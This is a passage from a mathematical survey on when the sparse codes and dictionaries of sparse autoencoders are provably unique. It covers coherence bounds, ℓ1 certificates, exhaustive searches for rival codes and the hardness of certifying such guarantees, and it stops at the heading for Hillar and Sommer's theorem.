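Tropp's proof gives a C of about 12, and he notes that the theorem improves on the older bound only when d is quite large. With μ = 1/√d, the two bounds cross near d = 1,000,000.

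Dictionaries that are not tight frames need a second condition, on the spectral norm ‖D‖, the largest factor by which D stretches a vector. Its square is at least m/d, with equality for tight frames. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) compares two of Tropp's results. Up to constants, one requires μ below 1/√(k log k) and ‖D‖² below m/k, while the other allows μ up to 1/log m but requires ‖D‖² below m/(k log m).

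Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, use the second pair of conditions to prove that an ℓ1 method finds the code. Their model draws the support uniformly and sets each sign by a fair coin flip, but the sizes can be anything. They assume μ ≤ A₀/log m and

k ≤ c₀ · m/(‖D‖² log m),

where A₀ and c₀ are constants. The activation may contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Candès and Plan minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an ℓ1 penalty, a method known as the lasso. If every non-zero entry exceeds 8σ√(2 log m) in size, the lasso finds exactly the right support and signs with high probability. Bandeira and colleagues cite a noiseless counterpart for complex codes with random phases, where ℓ1 minimisation recovers the values exactly.

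For a tight frame with d = 768 and m = 4,096, the limit is k ≤ 768c₀/log 4,096, or about 92c₀. Candès and Plan do not specify c₀, but their proof shows that it is small. One step bounds the typical size of ‖D_SᵀD_S − I‖ by

30μ log m + 13√(2k‖D‖² log m/m)

and needs this to be below 1/4. At the smallest possible coherence, the first term alone is already 8.1. The proof therefore covers no code at all for a dictionary of this shape.

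In practice, ℓ1 minimisation does much better than the theorem guarantees. For a Gaussian dictionary of the same shape, the statistical dimension puts the transition from success to failure near 180 atoms. The theorem contributes the order of growth and an explanation of why typical codes are easier to recover than the worst ones.

The restriction to typical codes is necessary even at low coherence. Candès and Plan describe a constant signal in 256 dimensions that has a 24-atom code in a dictionary of spikes and sinusoids, but for which the lasso selects all 256 spikes.

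### What the support does and what the signs do

Randomness in the support and randomness in the signs have separate jobs in this proof. As in the Fourier case, the proof needs a dual certificate whose inner product with every inactive atom is below 1 in absolute value. For an inactive atom a, the natural candidate gives the inner product

Σ over S of w_i · sign(z_i), where w = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀa.

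When the support is drawn uniformly at random, the active atoms are nearly orthogonal, so w is close to D_Sᵀa, the vector of inner products between a and the active atoms. The random draw also keeps the Euclidean norm of this vector small. In a tight frame, the squared inner products of a with all other atoms sum to m/d − 1, and the atoms in a random support account for about k/m of that total. For k = 40 in the dictionary of 4,096 atoms, the squared norm of w is about 0.042, so its norm is about 0.21.

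Now consider the signs. An adversary who chooses them after seeing the support can make all 40 terms positive, and the sum can then be as large as √40 × 0.21, or 1.3. In general this worst case grows like k/√d, which brings back the square-root barrier. With independent fair signs, the terms mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the sum reaches 1 by 2exp(−1/(2‖w‖²)), about 0.0015% for each inactive atom. Over all 4,056 inactive atoms, the total is about 6%. (These figures ignore the inner products among the active atoms, which make w slightly longer.)

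As in the Fourier case, generic values can replace random signs in guaranteeing that the sparsest code is unique. Tropp's 2010 paper covers tight frames with coherence below a constant divided by log m, and allows up to order d/log m atoms. For all but a fraction of order 1/m of the supports, any continuous distribution of values gives a unique sparsest code with probability one.

For approximate reconstruction, Bandeira and colleagues note that stability guarantees based on random supports are notably weaker than those based on the RIP.

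### Near-parallel pairs

A dictionary can work for most uniformly drawn supports and still fail on the combinations of features that actually occur. One such dictionary has 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions: an orthonormal basis of 768 atoms, 3,308 independent random atoms, and one near copy of each of 20 random atoms, with an inner product of 0.999 between each copy and its original. Its coherence of 0.999 violates every condition above, but only 20 of the 8,386,560 pairs of atoms cause the violation.

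A uniformly drawn support of 40 atoms contains both members of a given pair with probability (40 × 39)/(4,096 × 4,095), about 0.009%, and at least one of the 20 pairs with probability about 0.19%. Since 40 is far below the transition near 180, ℓ1 minimisation should succeed on almost all the other supports. An analyst who tested 1,000 random supports would draw about two that contain a pair and could easily conclude that the dictionary was sound.

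If a and b form such a pair and are both active with weights 1 and −1, they contribute a − b, a vector of length √0.002, or about 0.045. Its coefficients in the orthonormal basis have absolute values that sum to at most √768 × 0.045, about 1.24, whereas those of the original weights sum to 2. Replacing the two weights with these coefficients lowers the total, whatever the weights of the other 38 atoms, so ℓ1 minimisation fails. The same replacement works for any two weights of opposite sign.

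If the weights have the same sign, ℓ1 minimisation may recover them from an exact activation, but a small error is enough to hide b. The vectors a + b and 2a differ by 0.045, about 2% of their length. With a tolerance of that size, 2a is an acceptable code and uses one fewer atom. Someone reading features off the sparsest acceptable code would conclude that b was absent.

How often this happens depends on how features occur together. Suppose the two atoms in each pair are always active together, in about 1% of codes, as often as any single atom was before. If the pairs are independent, at least one pair is active in about 18% of codes, compared with 0.19% under uniform supports. Each atom is active equally often in both cases, so counting how often each feature fires would not reveal the difference.

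Recovery can fail even for uniformly random supports if the dictionary contains many pairs of identical or nearly parallel atoms. Tropp's example combines two copies of one orthonormal basis. A random support of size k contains both copies of about k²/(4d) atoms on average, so duplicates become likely once k passes 2√d. Candès and Plan pair every atom with a nearly parallel partner and draw random codes with about 2√d non-zero entries. With probability close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%, some pair then receives opposite weights, and the lasso's error can be arbitrarily large. Typical-support theorems therefore need some limit on coherence, although a few such pairs do little harm under uniform sampling.

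### Unequal and dependent features

Real features do not all occur equally often. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2020) allows for this by including each atom j in the support independently with probability p_j, where the probabilities sum to k. A second version keeps only the draws with exactly k atoms.

Their theorem for ℓ1 minimisation also assumes random signs. Recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if μ ≤ 1/(4 log(220m/ε)) and, for every atom a_i,

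Σ over j ≠ i of p_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩² ≤ 1/(16e² log(220m/ε)).

A third condition requires the matrix with off-diagonal entries √(p_i p_j)⟨a_i, a_j⟩ to have norm at most 1/(4e²). The sum above is the expected squared overlap between a_i and the other active atoms. Frequent atoms therefore have to be less coherent with the rest than rare atoms do.

An experiment on patches of a photograph illustrates why the weighting matters. Ruetz and Schnass compared two ways of choosing 512 measurements for patches of 64 × 64 pixels, using wavelets as the sparse representation. The second way gave a higher coherence than the first (0.98 against 0.89), but the square root of the largest weighted sum was lower (0.84 against 3.80), and so was the mean squared error of ℓ1 recovery (0.06 against 0.18). This is evidence that the weighted sum helps predict the recovery error, but it does not test the theorem, because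 neither choice satisfies the theorem's conditions and the patches are only approximately sparse.

The constants are explicit and better than those in the proof by Candès and Plan, but they are still too large for the theorem to apply to a dictionary with 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms. At ε = 0.01 the theorem requires μ ≤ 0.014, which is below the Welch bound of 0.0325. If we keep the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, assume the best possible coherence and make all atoms equally likely, the theorem requires about 89,000 dimensions for codes with 40 atoms.

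Random signs are also a poor model for codes whose nonzero entries are all positive, as in most SAEs. Ruetz and Schnass prove recovery without random signs for orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all the weights after each pick. Their result requires a condition on the sizes of the weights. If the sizes decay geometrically, k can be of order d/log m in a sufficiently incoherent tight frame, but if they are all equal, the condition limits k to order √d.

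Neither sampling model allows positively correlated features. The first includes each atom independently. The second fixes the size of the support, which introduces a weak negative dependence because one atom's presence leaves less room for the others.

Two other results include stronger dependence. Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, considers large dictionaries, such as wavelet dictionaries, in which many atoms are nearly parallel and most random supports are badly conditioned. She selects each atom independently at random, then rejects the support if any two chosen atoms have an inner product above a cutoff μ₀. For a tight frame and a small enough cutoff, the accepted supports are well conditioned with high probability, up to an expected size of order d/log m. This model suits signals in which similar atoms exclude each other,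 but it does not cover signals in which two nearly parallel atoms are active together. The theorem covers only conditioning, so recovery by ℓ1 minimisation would need a further argument.

*Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) comes closer to modeling features that occur together. It divides the atoms into fixed blocks and draws whole blocks at random, so the atoms in a block are always active together. Its conditions include a measure of how far the atoms within a block are from orthogonal. A block of two near-parallel atoms is badly conditioned, and so is any selection of blocks that includes it. Features that co-occur only sometimes, or that belong to several overlapping groups, do not fit this model.

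A guarantee for uniformly random supports need not hold for supports drawn another way. Suppose all 4,096 features come in 2,048 fixed pairs, and each code activates 20 pairs. Only about one in 5 × 10⁴⁸ of all supports with 40 atoms has this form. At m = 4,096, the theorem of Candès and Plan would allow a failure probability of roughly one in 10,000 even if its constants were favourable, so every support that occurs could be among the exceptions.

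### The flip test

Medical imaging shows how far a method's success can depend on which supports occur. An MRI scanner measures some of the Fourier coefficients of an image, and ℓ1 minimisation then looks for a sparse set of wavelet coefficients that fits them. The dictionary is the sampled part of the Fourier transform multiplied by the inverse wavelet transform. Bastounis and Hansen (2017), in *On the Absence of Uniform Recovery in Many Real-World Applications*, use a simple procedure, the flip test, to find out whether such a dictionary works for all codes of a given sparsity:

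1. Take a sparse code for a real image that ℓ1 minimisation recovers exactly.
2. Reverse the order of its entries, which changes the support but not the number of non-zero entries or their sizes.
3. Compute the new measurements with the same dictionary and run ℓ1 minimisation again.
4. If recovery fails, set non-zero entries to zero until it succeeds, and count how many remain.

They ran the test on three images with measurement schemes used in practice. The third uses the Hadamard transform, which is used in some kinds of microscopy, instead of the Fourier transform.

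| Measurements | Share taken | Non-zeros recovered, original order | Non-zeros recovered, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 12% | 121,923 | 329 |
| Fourier | 97% | 1,850,917 | 143 |
| Hadamard | 16% | 167,772 | 4 |

Each failure in reversed order is a counterexample to uniform recovery. In the first row, ℓ1 minimisation failed to recover a code with 330 non-zero entries, so no uniform guarantee for this dictionary can cover all codes with that many. The actual limit could be much lower, because Bastounis and Hansen tried only one reordering and one way of deleting entries. A uniform guarantee therefore cannot explain the recovery of an image with 121,923 non-zero coefficients.

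Wavelets come in levels, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and natural images use a large share of the coarse wavelets but a small share of the fine ones. Each level also corresponds roughly to its own band of frequencies, so the dictionary is close to block diagonal. Sampling therefore works well when it measures low frequencies densely and high frequencies sparsely. Reversing the code moves its dense part into the fine levels, where there are too few measurements to recover it.

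*On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (Bastounis and Hansen, 2014), an earlier version of the work, makes the argument with a simplified model in which the dictionary is exactly block diagonal and an image has about s non-zero coefficients in each of L levels. A good pattern takes just enough measurements in the finest level to recover s coefficients there. A uniform guarantee for all codes with Ls non-zero entries would have to cover codes whose non-zero entries are all in that level, and there are too few measurements to recover those codes.

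Under the same model, recovery would probably fail for most supports too, although the flip test does not draw supports at random. In a two-dimensional wavelet transform, the finest level contains three quarters of all coefficients, so about three quarters of the Ls entries in a uniformly drawn support would fall there. With eight levels, that is six times as many as the sampling pattern allows for. ℓ1 minimisation works on these images because their supports are atypical in a way the sampling pattern's designers anticipated.

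Candès and Plan had already noted that choosing supports uniformly at random may be a poor model for images, since large wavelet coefficients tend to be at low frequencies. They expected similar theorems to hold for other models. Bastounis and Hansen argue that giving each coefficient its own weight does not solve the problem, because one can still move non-zero entries into a single level without raising the weighted total.

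They propose limiting the number of non-zero entries in each level separately. A version of the RIP restricted to codes within these limits guarantees stable recovery of all such codes, and Li and Adcock have shown that large classes of matrices satisfy it. This guarantee doesn't require random supports or signs, but whoever applies it must know the levels and their limits in advance.

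## Checking uniqueness for one given vector

Limits on the sparsity of each level describe a whole class of codes. An analyst who already has a dictionary D and a code z may need only a proof that the activation x = Dz has no other code of some stated kind. Nothing in this problem is random, so the answer doesn't depend on probability. A computer can quickly check whether z is the unique ℓ1 minimiser. The general methods for checking whether z is the unique sparsest code are searches, which can take too long to be practical.

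### The ℓ1 certificate

Let S be the support of z. Then z is the unique ℓ1 solution for x if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The atoms in S are linearly independent.
2. Some vector h has inner product sign(z_i) with each atom a_i in S, and an inner product below 1 in absolute value with every other atom.

The vector h is an exact dual certificate, which Candès and Plan approximated with Gross's golfing scheme. Once we have h, the proof that z is unique takes one line. If z′ is a different code for x, then

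Σ|z_i| = Σ z_i⟨a_i, h⟩ = ⟨x, h⟩ = Σ z′_i⟨a_i, h⟩ < Σ|z′_i|.

The first equality follows from condition 2 on the support, and the next two hold because both codes give x. The atoms in S are linearly independent, so z′ must use some atom outside S, which makes the inequality strict.

Zhang, Yin and Cheng (2012), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in ℓ1 minimization*, proved the converse, that every unique ℓ1 solution has such an h. A linear program finds it. The unknowns are the d entries of h and a number t, and the program makes t as small as possible subject to

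⟨a_i, h⟩ = sign(z_i) for i in S, and −t ≤ ⟨a_j, h⟩ ≤ t for j outside S.

If the active atoms are independent, a certificate exists exactly when the smallest t is below 1. By linear programming duality, this smallest t equals the largest value of

|Σ over S of sign(z_i)·v_i| / Σ outside S of |v_j|

over all non-zero kernel vectors v. The earlier criterion for Gaussian dictionaries says that z is the unique ℓ1 solution exactly when this ratio is always below 1, which proves the converse. When the smallest t is 1 or more, the solver can also return a kernel vector that attains the ratio. Adding a small multiple of that vector to z, with the right sign, gives another code whose sum of absolute values is no larger. Either answer therefore comes with a proof that anyone can check with a few multiplications.

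For d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40, the program has 769 unknowns, 40 equations and 8,112 inequalities, which is routine for standard software. An analyst who obtained z by ℓ1 minimisation may not need to solve it. Zhang and colleagues point out that several interior-point solvers return a dual vector that has inner products of ±1 with as few atoms as possible. In that case, z is unique if and only if those atoms are exactly the ones in S and are independent.

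Neither condition depends on the sizes of the entries, so one h certifies uniqueness for every code with the same support and signs. *Testable uniqueness conditions for empirical assessment of undersampling levels* (2014), a paper on x-ray tomography, gives an equivalent condition in which inner products outside S may equal ±1, as long as all the atoms with inner product ±1 are linearly independent. The certificate for z therefore still works after we set some entries of z to zero.

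### Certificates in the four-atom dictionary

On the support {1, 2, 3} of the four-atom dictionary, the three equations determine h. The signs (+, +, −) give h = (1, 1, −1), whose inner product with the diagonal atom is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The certificate is therefore valid, and (a, b, −c, 0) is the unique ℓ1 solution for all positive a, b and c. The signs (+, +, +) give h = (1, 1, 1), whose inner product with the diagonal atom is √3, so no certificate exists. On this support, a certificate exists for every sign pattern except the two with all signs equal, which is six of the eight.

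The code (1, 1, 0, 0) leaves the third entry of h free. With h = (1, 1, −0.5), the other two inner products are −0.5 and about 0.87, so this code passes. The equally sparse code (0, 0, −1, √3) from the first section has a larger sum of absolute values, so the certificate does not exclude it. ℓ1 uniqueness therefore does not prove that the sparsest code is unique.

The same h certifies (2, 1, 0, 0), which is in fact the only two-atom code for the vector it represents. A test that uses only supports and signs cannot distinguish these two codes.

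*Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (Zhao, 2012) studies the same mismatch for non-negative codes. In one example, three non-negative codes with two atoms each give the same activation. Their coefficients sum to 0.33, 0.6 and 5, and ℓ1 minimisation returns the first. Ties are unsurprising there, because two rows of the dictionary are identical and the atoms lie in a plane. The example still shows that a sparsest code can be the unique ℓ1 minimiser while other sparsest codes exist.

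### All signs on one support

Activations with the same support can have different signs. Tropp's exact recovery condition, published in 2004, covers all sign patterns on a support S at once. The projection of each inactive atom a_j onto the span of the active atoms is a weighted sum of those active atoms. The condition requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to less than 1 for every j.

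These are the weights w_i from the previous section. The natural certificate described there, the shortest h that satisfies the equations on S, has inner product Σ w_i·sign(z_i) with a_j, which is at most Σ|w_i| for any choice of signs. For 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and a support of 40, the check takes roughly 10⁸ multiplications, so it needs even less computation than the linear program.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a longer h may work when the shortest one fails. On the support {1, 2} of the four-atom dictionary, the two weights for the diagonal atom are each 1/√3 and sum to about 1.15, so the condition fails even though all four sign patterns have certificates. Checking all sign patterns exactly may require one linear program for each pair of opposite patterns, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹ programs when k = 40.

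Passing the condition also does not rule out another equally sparse code. Consider a dictionary with the atoms e1, e2, a3 = (−1/6, −1/6, c) and a4 = (1/6, 1/6, c), where c = √(17/18). For the support {1, 2}, the absolute weights sum to only 1/3 for each inactive atom, but e1 + e2 has a second two-atom code, 3a4 − 3a3. The weights in this code are large because a3 and a4 point in similar directions, and ℓ1 minimisation excludes it only because of those large weights.

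### Non-negative codes

For non-negative codes, a single linear program can exclude every rival, however many atoms it uses. Suppose the active atoms are independent and some vector h is orthogonal to all of them but has a positive inner product with every inactive atom. If z′ is any non-negative code for x, then

0 = ⟨x, h⟩ = Σ outside S of z′_j⟨a_j, h⟩.

Every term on the right is non-negative, so z′ uses no inactive atom and must equal z. Geometrically, h defines a hyperplane through the origin that contains the active atoms, and all the others lie strictly on one side of it. The converse also holds, because if no such h exists, duality gives a kernel vector that Donoho and Tanner's criterion forbids.

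In the four-atom dictionary, h = (0, 0, 1) proves that (2, 1, 0, 0) is the only non-negative code for its activation. It proves the same for (1, 1, 0, 0), since the other two-atom code for that activation has a negative entry. No separating vector exists for the diagonal atom alone, because h1, h2 and h3 would all have to be positive and sum to zero.

A non-negative code can be the unique ℓ1 solution among non-negative codes even when no separating vector exists. Zhao's certificate for this case must have an inner product of exactly 1 with each atom in the support and less than 1 with every other atom, with no lower limit. One of his certificates has an inner product of −7 with an inactive atom.

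The available checks differ in which codes they cover and which rivals they exclude:

| Check | Codes covered | Rivals excluded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 certificate | one support and sign pattern, any sizes | codes with an equal or smaller sum of absolute values | one linear program |
| Exact recovery condition | one support, any signs and sizes | codes with an equal or smaller sum of absolute values | one projection per inactive atom |
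| Separating vector | non-negative codes on one support | all other non-negative codes | one linear program |
| Exhaustive or mixed-integer search | one code | all codes with at most k atoms | up to C(m, k) least-squares problems |

### Searching for sparse rivals

When weights can have either sign, ruling out every other decomposition with at most k atoms generally requires a search. The simplest search tries every set of k atoms and uses least squares to compute how closely each set can approximate x. With 100 atoms and k = 5, there are about 75 million sets, which a computer can check, but with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶, which is too many.

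A mixed-integer program is a better way to organise the search. It assigns each atom a binary variable b_i, requires |z′_i| ≤ M·b_i for a large constant M, and allows at most k of the b_i to equal 1. If z uses exactly k atoms, any k-sparse code with a different support omits at least one of them. We can therefore run k separate searches, deleting a different one of these atoms from the dictionary each time and checking whether x still has a k-sparse code in the remaining atoms.

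Each search uses branch and bound. The solver fixes some switches and lets the rest take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the limit on the number of atoms into a limit on the sum of absolute values. This relaxed problem is convex and easy to solve. If no solution to it reproduces x closely enough, no code in that branch does either, so the solver discards the branch. Otherwise it fixes another switch and repeats the test. The result covers only rivals with weights up to M, so M has to be large enough. In the example with the atoms a3 and a4, the search would miss the rival if M were 2.

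*A Generic Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for ℓ0-Penalized Problems with Supplementary Material* (2025) points out that general-purpose solvers can solve such programs but do not exploit the structure of sparse problems. It derives the tightest convex lower bound for a broad family of penalties. *A New Branch-and-Bound Pruning Framework for ℓ0-Regularized Problems* (2024) addresses how to discard branches sooner. *El0ps* (2025) is a Python toolbox for solving these problems exactly.

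These solvers minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each atom, instead of fixing k. They can still prove that no rival exists. If the cost uses the squared error, any rival with at most k atoms and error at most ε has a penalised cost of at most ε² + λk. If the minimum cost after removing an active atom from the dictionary exceeds this bound, every rival must use that atom. If this holds for each active atom, the support is unique. A minimum at or below the bound is inconclusive unless the code that attains it is itself a rival.

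Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab reported in *Sparse regression at scale* (2022) that their exact solver could handle about ten million candidate atoms in problems that also penalized the squared length of the code. Earlier exact methods had struggled at about ten thousand. The number of atoms doesn't predict difficulty well, though. Lower bounds eliminate most branches early when one code fits much better than all others, but the solver has to examine a large share of the branches when many codes fit almost equally well, which is also when an analyst is most likely to doubt uniqueness.

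### Uniqueness within an error

An SAE's reconstruction is only approximate, so a useful definition of uniqueness has to allow some error. Let z have exactly k non-zero entries and satisfy ‖x − Dz‖ ≤ ε. Its support S is unique within ε if every k-sparse code z′ with ‖x − Dz′‖ ≤ ε also has support S. The k in this definition has to match the number of atoms in z, because if k were larger and the error were below ε, we could add an unused atom with a tiny weight and get a different support.

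If the support S is unique within ε, so are the signs of the coefficients. Suppose two acceptable codes on S gave some atom opposite signs. Every weighted average of the two codes would also be acceptable, because its error is at most the larger of their two errors. One of these averages gives the atom a coefficient of zero, so its support is smaller than S, which contradicts uniqueness. The sizes of the coefficients can still vary, but any two acceptable codes differ by at most 2ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of active atoms.

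Atoms with small weights easily break uniqueness. If z has error r, removing an atom with weight z_i leaves an error of at most r + |z_i|. Any active atom with |z_i| ≤ ε − r can therefore be removed without the error exceeding ε.

For the code (2, 1, 0, 0) in the four-atom dictionary, the activation lies at distances 0.71, 0.71, 1, 1.41 and 2 from the planes spanned by the other five pairs of atoms, so its support is unique for any error tolerance ε below 0.71. For (1, 0.9, 0, 0), the nearest plane is 0.07 away, so another pair of atoms fits the activation to within an error of 0.1. The two codes have the same support and signs, so they have the same ℓ1 certificate.

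A single rival code refutes uniqueness, and anyone can check it by computing its error. A quick way to look for one is to swap one active atom for an inactive one and refit the weights. With 40 active atoms out of 4,096, there are 162,240 such swaps and 6.4 billion double swaps. If this search finds no rival, one may still exist with a support that differs in more atoms.

To prove uniqueness, branch and bound has to show that the error exceeds ε in every branch. Suppose the solver runs out of time first, and the smallest lower bound on the error among the unfinished branches is L. The partial result still proves that the support is unique within any tolerance below both L and ε, provided that z meets that tolerance.

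Zhang and colleagues extended the ℓ1 certificate to approximate reconstruction by proving that the same two conditions determine whether a given lasso solution is unique. This excludes a second minimizer of the lasso objective, but a code with a slightly higher objective value may still fit within ε and use other atoms.

### Checking every code at once

A uniform guarantee would make these individual checks unnecessary, but one would first have to verify that it holds for the dictionary. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* that computing the spark is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. They convert the problem of finding a clique, a set of graph vertices that are all connected to each other, into a question about dependent atoms.

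To look for a clique of five vertices, for example, Tillmann and Pfetsch build a matrix with one column per edge of the graph. Each vertex has a row, with a 1 in the columns of the edges that touch it. Four more rows contain large numbers that prevent accidental dependences. The ten edges of a five-vertex clique give ten columns with non-zero entries in only nine rows, five for the vertices and the four extra ones, so these columns are dependent. They show that no smaller set of columns is dependent, and that a dependent set of ten always comes from a clique. The spark is therefore 10 exactly when the graph has a clique of five vertices.

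It is also NP-hard to compute the best constant in the RIP or in the null space property. The null space result matters more for ℓ1 minimisation, because the null space property is necessary and sufficient for ℓ1 minimisation to recover every k-sparse code.

*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof that testing the RIP with a given constant δ is NP-hard. The reduction uses a δ too close to 1 to be useful for stable recovery. The difficulty is not limited to such values, though. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) cites a later result that the problem stays NP-hard even when every input either has the RIP or is far from having it.

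### Certifying a typical random dictionary

NP-hardness concerns the worst dictionaries, and a typical one might be easier to check. *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2011) gave early evidence against this, based on the presumed difficulty of finding dense subgraphs. In *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016), Wang, Berthet and Plan define a certifier as a procedure that never approves a matrix without the RIP and approves at least two thirds of random ones. Coherence provides a fast certifier when d is at least of order k² log m, but random dictionaries have the RIP with far fewer dimensions, of order k log m. Wang and colleagues proved that no fast certifier covers the range of d well below k² unless there is a fast way to detect a dense subgraph hidden in a random graph.

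Ding and colleagues estimate that certifying the RIP at level s in that range takes about m^(s²/d) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias matches this estimate. It computes the RIP constant at a lower level r by checking all sets of r atoms, then bounds the constant at level s using the fact that the constant grows at most roughly in proportion to the level. The coherence bound is the case r = 2. A larger r gives a better bound but takes more time.

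These savings may not be enough at realistic sizes. Codes with 40 atoms require s = 80. With d = 768 and m = 4,096, r must then be about (s² ln m)/d, or 69, even if we ignore constants and accept a δ near 1. The algorithm would have to check about 10¹⁵¹ sets of atoms, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ for a full search, and neither is feasible.

Ding and colleagues derive their lower bound by comparing a Gaussian dictionary with one that nearly sends a hidden sparse vector to zero. A certifier must approve most Gaussian dictionaries and reject those of the second kind, so it could distinguish the two. Ding and colleagues proved that low-degree polynomials in the dictionary's entries cannot do so. To extend this result to other algorithms, they assume the low-degree conjecture that, roughly, when such polynomials fail, every algorithm of comparable running time also fails.

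*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) has since disproved a formal version of that conjecture for longer running times, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the standard polynomial-time version. Both papers use specially constructed distributions, so neither gives a faster way to certify the RIP. The result about low-degree polynomials still holds without any assumption, but it is weaker evidence about all algorithms than it was in 2020.

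### What rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that the logic problem 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Their algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. None of the results above on spark or the RIP assumed ETH. It does appear in estimates of how long it takes to search for a sparse code of one given vector:

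| Task | Lower bound on time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, RIP constant or null space constant of an arbitrary dictionary | more than polynomial | P ≠ NP |
| Certifying the RIP for most random dictionaries, d well below k² | more than polynomial | hidden dense subgraphs are hard to detect |
| Certifying the RIP at level s for most Gaussian dictionaries | about m^(s²/d) | low-degree conjecture (standard versions disproved) |
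| Finding a k-sparse code within a given error | about m^k | min-weight k-clique hypothesis (refuted) |
| Finding an exact k-sparse code | m^(ck) for some c > 0 | ETH (refuted) |

The last two rows come from *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021), which proves the bound of about m^k and attributes the exact-code bound to earlier work by Gupte and Lu. The m^k bound assumes that finding the lightest clique of k vertices in a weighted graph takes about as long as trying all of them. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted this assumption with an algorithm that lowers the exponent by a small constant times ⌊k/3⌋. A related bound in *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) relies on the same assumption, so it is no longer supported either.

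Gupte and Vaikuntanathan also base their bound on the difficulty of finding the lattice point closest to a given vector. But for the version they discuss in which the lattice coefficients are 0 or 1, this difficulty can no longer be relied on either. The squared distance is a sum of terms that each involve at most two coefficients. If we split the n coefficients into three groups and create a vertex for each assignment of values to a group, finding the closest point becomes finding a lightest triangle. The new algorithm does this in fewer than 2^((1−c)n) steps for some c > 0, as long as the numbers involved have at most on the order of n digits. This argument does not apply when the coefficients can be any integers.

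Brunner and colleagues show that slightly weaker forms of many ETH-based bounds hold under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Their method cannot distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. This is a serious limitation for sparse codes, because m^k = 2^(k log m) differs from 2^k only by the factor log m in the exponent.

Searching for a rival is NP-hard even when one code is already known. Tillmann and Pfetsch recall that it is NP-hard to decide whether a vector b has a code with at most k atoms. To reduce this problem to the search for a rival, for k ≥ 2, we add k new atoms that sum to b and give them entries in k − 1 new coordinates that cancel only when all k weights are equal. The new atoms give a known code for b. Any other code with at most k atoms cannot use any of them, so it solves the original problem.

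The 2026 refutations also do not speed up the search for rivals. The reductions turn clique problems into sparse-code problems, not the reverse, so a faster clique algorithm removes a reason to think the search must be slow but does not provide a faster search.

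## When the dictionary itself must be inferred from data

The guarantees so far concern the codes of a dictionary that is already known. Someone who trains an SAE starts with activations alone and infers the dictionary from them, so two separate claims need support:

- Code uniqueness: given D, the activation x has no other code with at most k atoms.
- Dictionary uniqueness: no other dictionary with m atoms gives every activation in the data a code with at most k atoms.

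The first claim holds for every k-sparse code if the spark of D exceeds 2k, regardless of the data. The second also depends on which features occur together in the data.

### Two features that always occur together

Take the coordinate vectors e1, e2 and e3 as the dictionary, with k = 2. They are independent, so every code is unique. Now suppose that features 1 and 2 always occur together, with varying weights. Their activations fill the plane of e1 and e2, and any two independent vectors in that plane describe them equally well, for example (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2. More samples of the same kind do not help. Nor does requiring non-negative weights, because

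z1·e1 + z2·e2 = (z1 + z2/2)·e1 + (z2/2)·(2e2 − e1).

To determine e1, we need activations that contain feature 1 without feature 2. Suppose some combine features 1 and 3, filling a second plane. With enough samples, an alternative dictionary of three atoms must span each plane with two of its atoms. Any two different pairs from three atoms share an atom, which must lie in both planes and is therefore a multiple of e1. The other two atoms stay undetermined until features 2 and 3 also occur together without feature 1.

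The dictionary can also be unique when some codes are not. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives an example with six atoms, e1 to e5 and v = e1 + e3 + e5, arranged in a circle so that only neighbours occur together. By the paper's theorem, 16 activations in general position on each of the six neighbouring pairs determine all six atoms. Yet the activation v − e1 equals e3 + e5, so it has two codes with two atoms each.

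Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to predict labels that depend on sparse hidden variables z only through a compressed measurement A*z. They prove that if the network has enough dimensions, the part of its activation that affects the prediction is Az, where A has the same kernel as A*. The two matrices then have the same spark, and if it exceeds 2k, z is the unique k-sparse solution given A. This result does not establish that A can be found from activations. Its added conditions, sparsity and a large spark, allow two features to always occur together, and dictionary learning cannot separate such features. Equal kernels also do not imply equal coherence, so A may be much less stable than A*.

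### Hillar and Sommer's theorem

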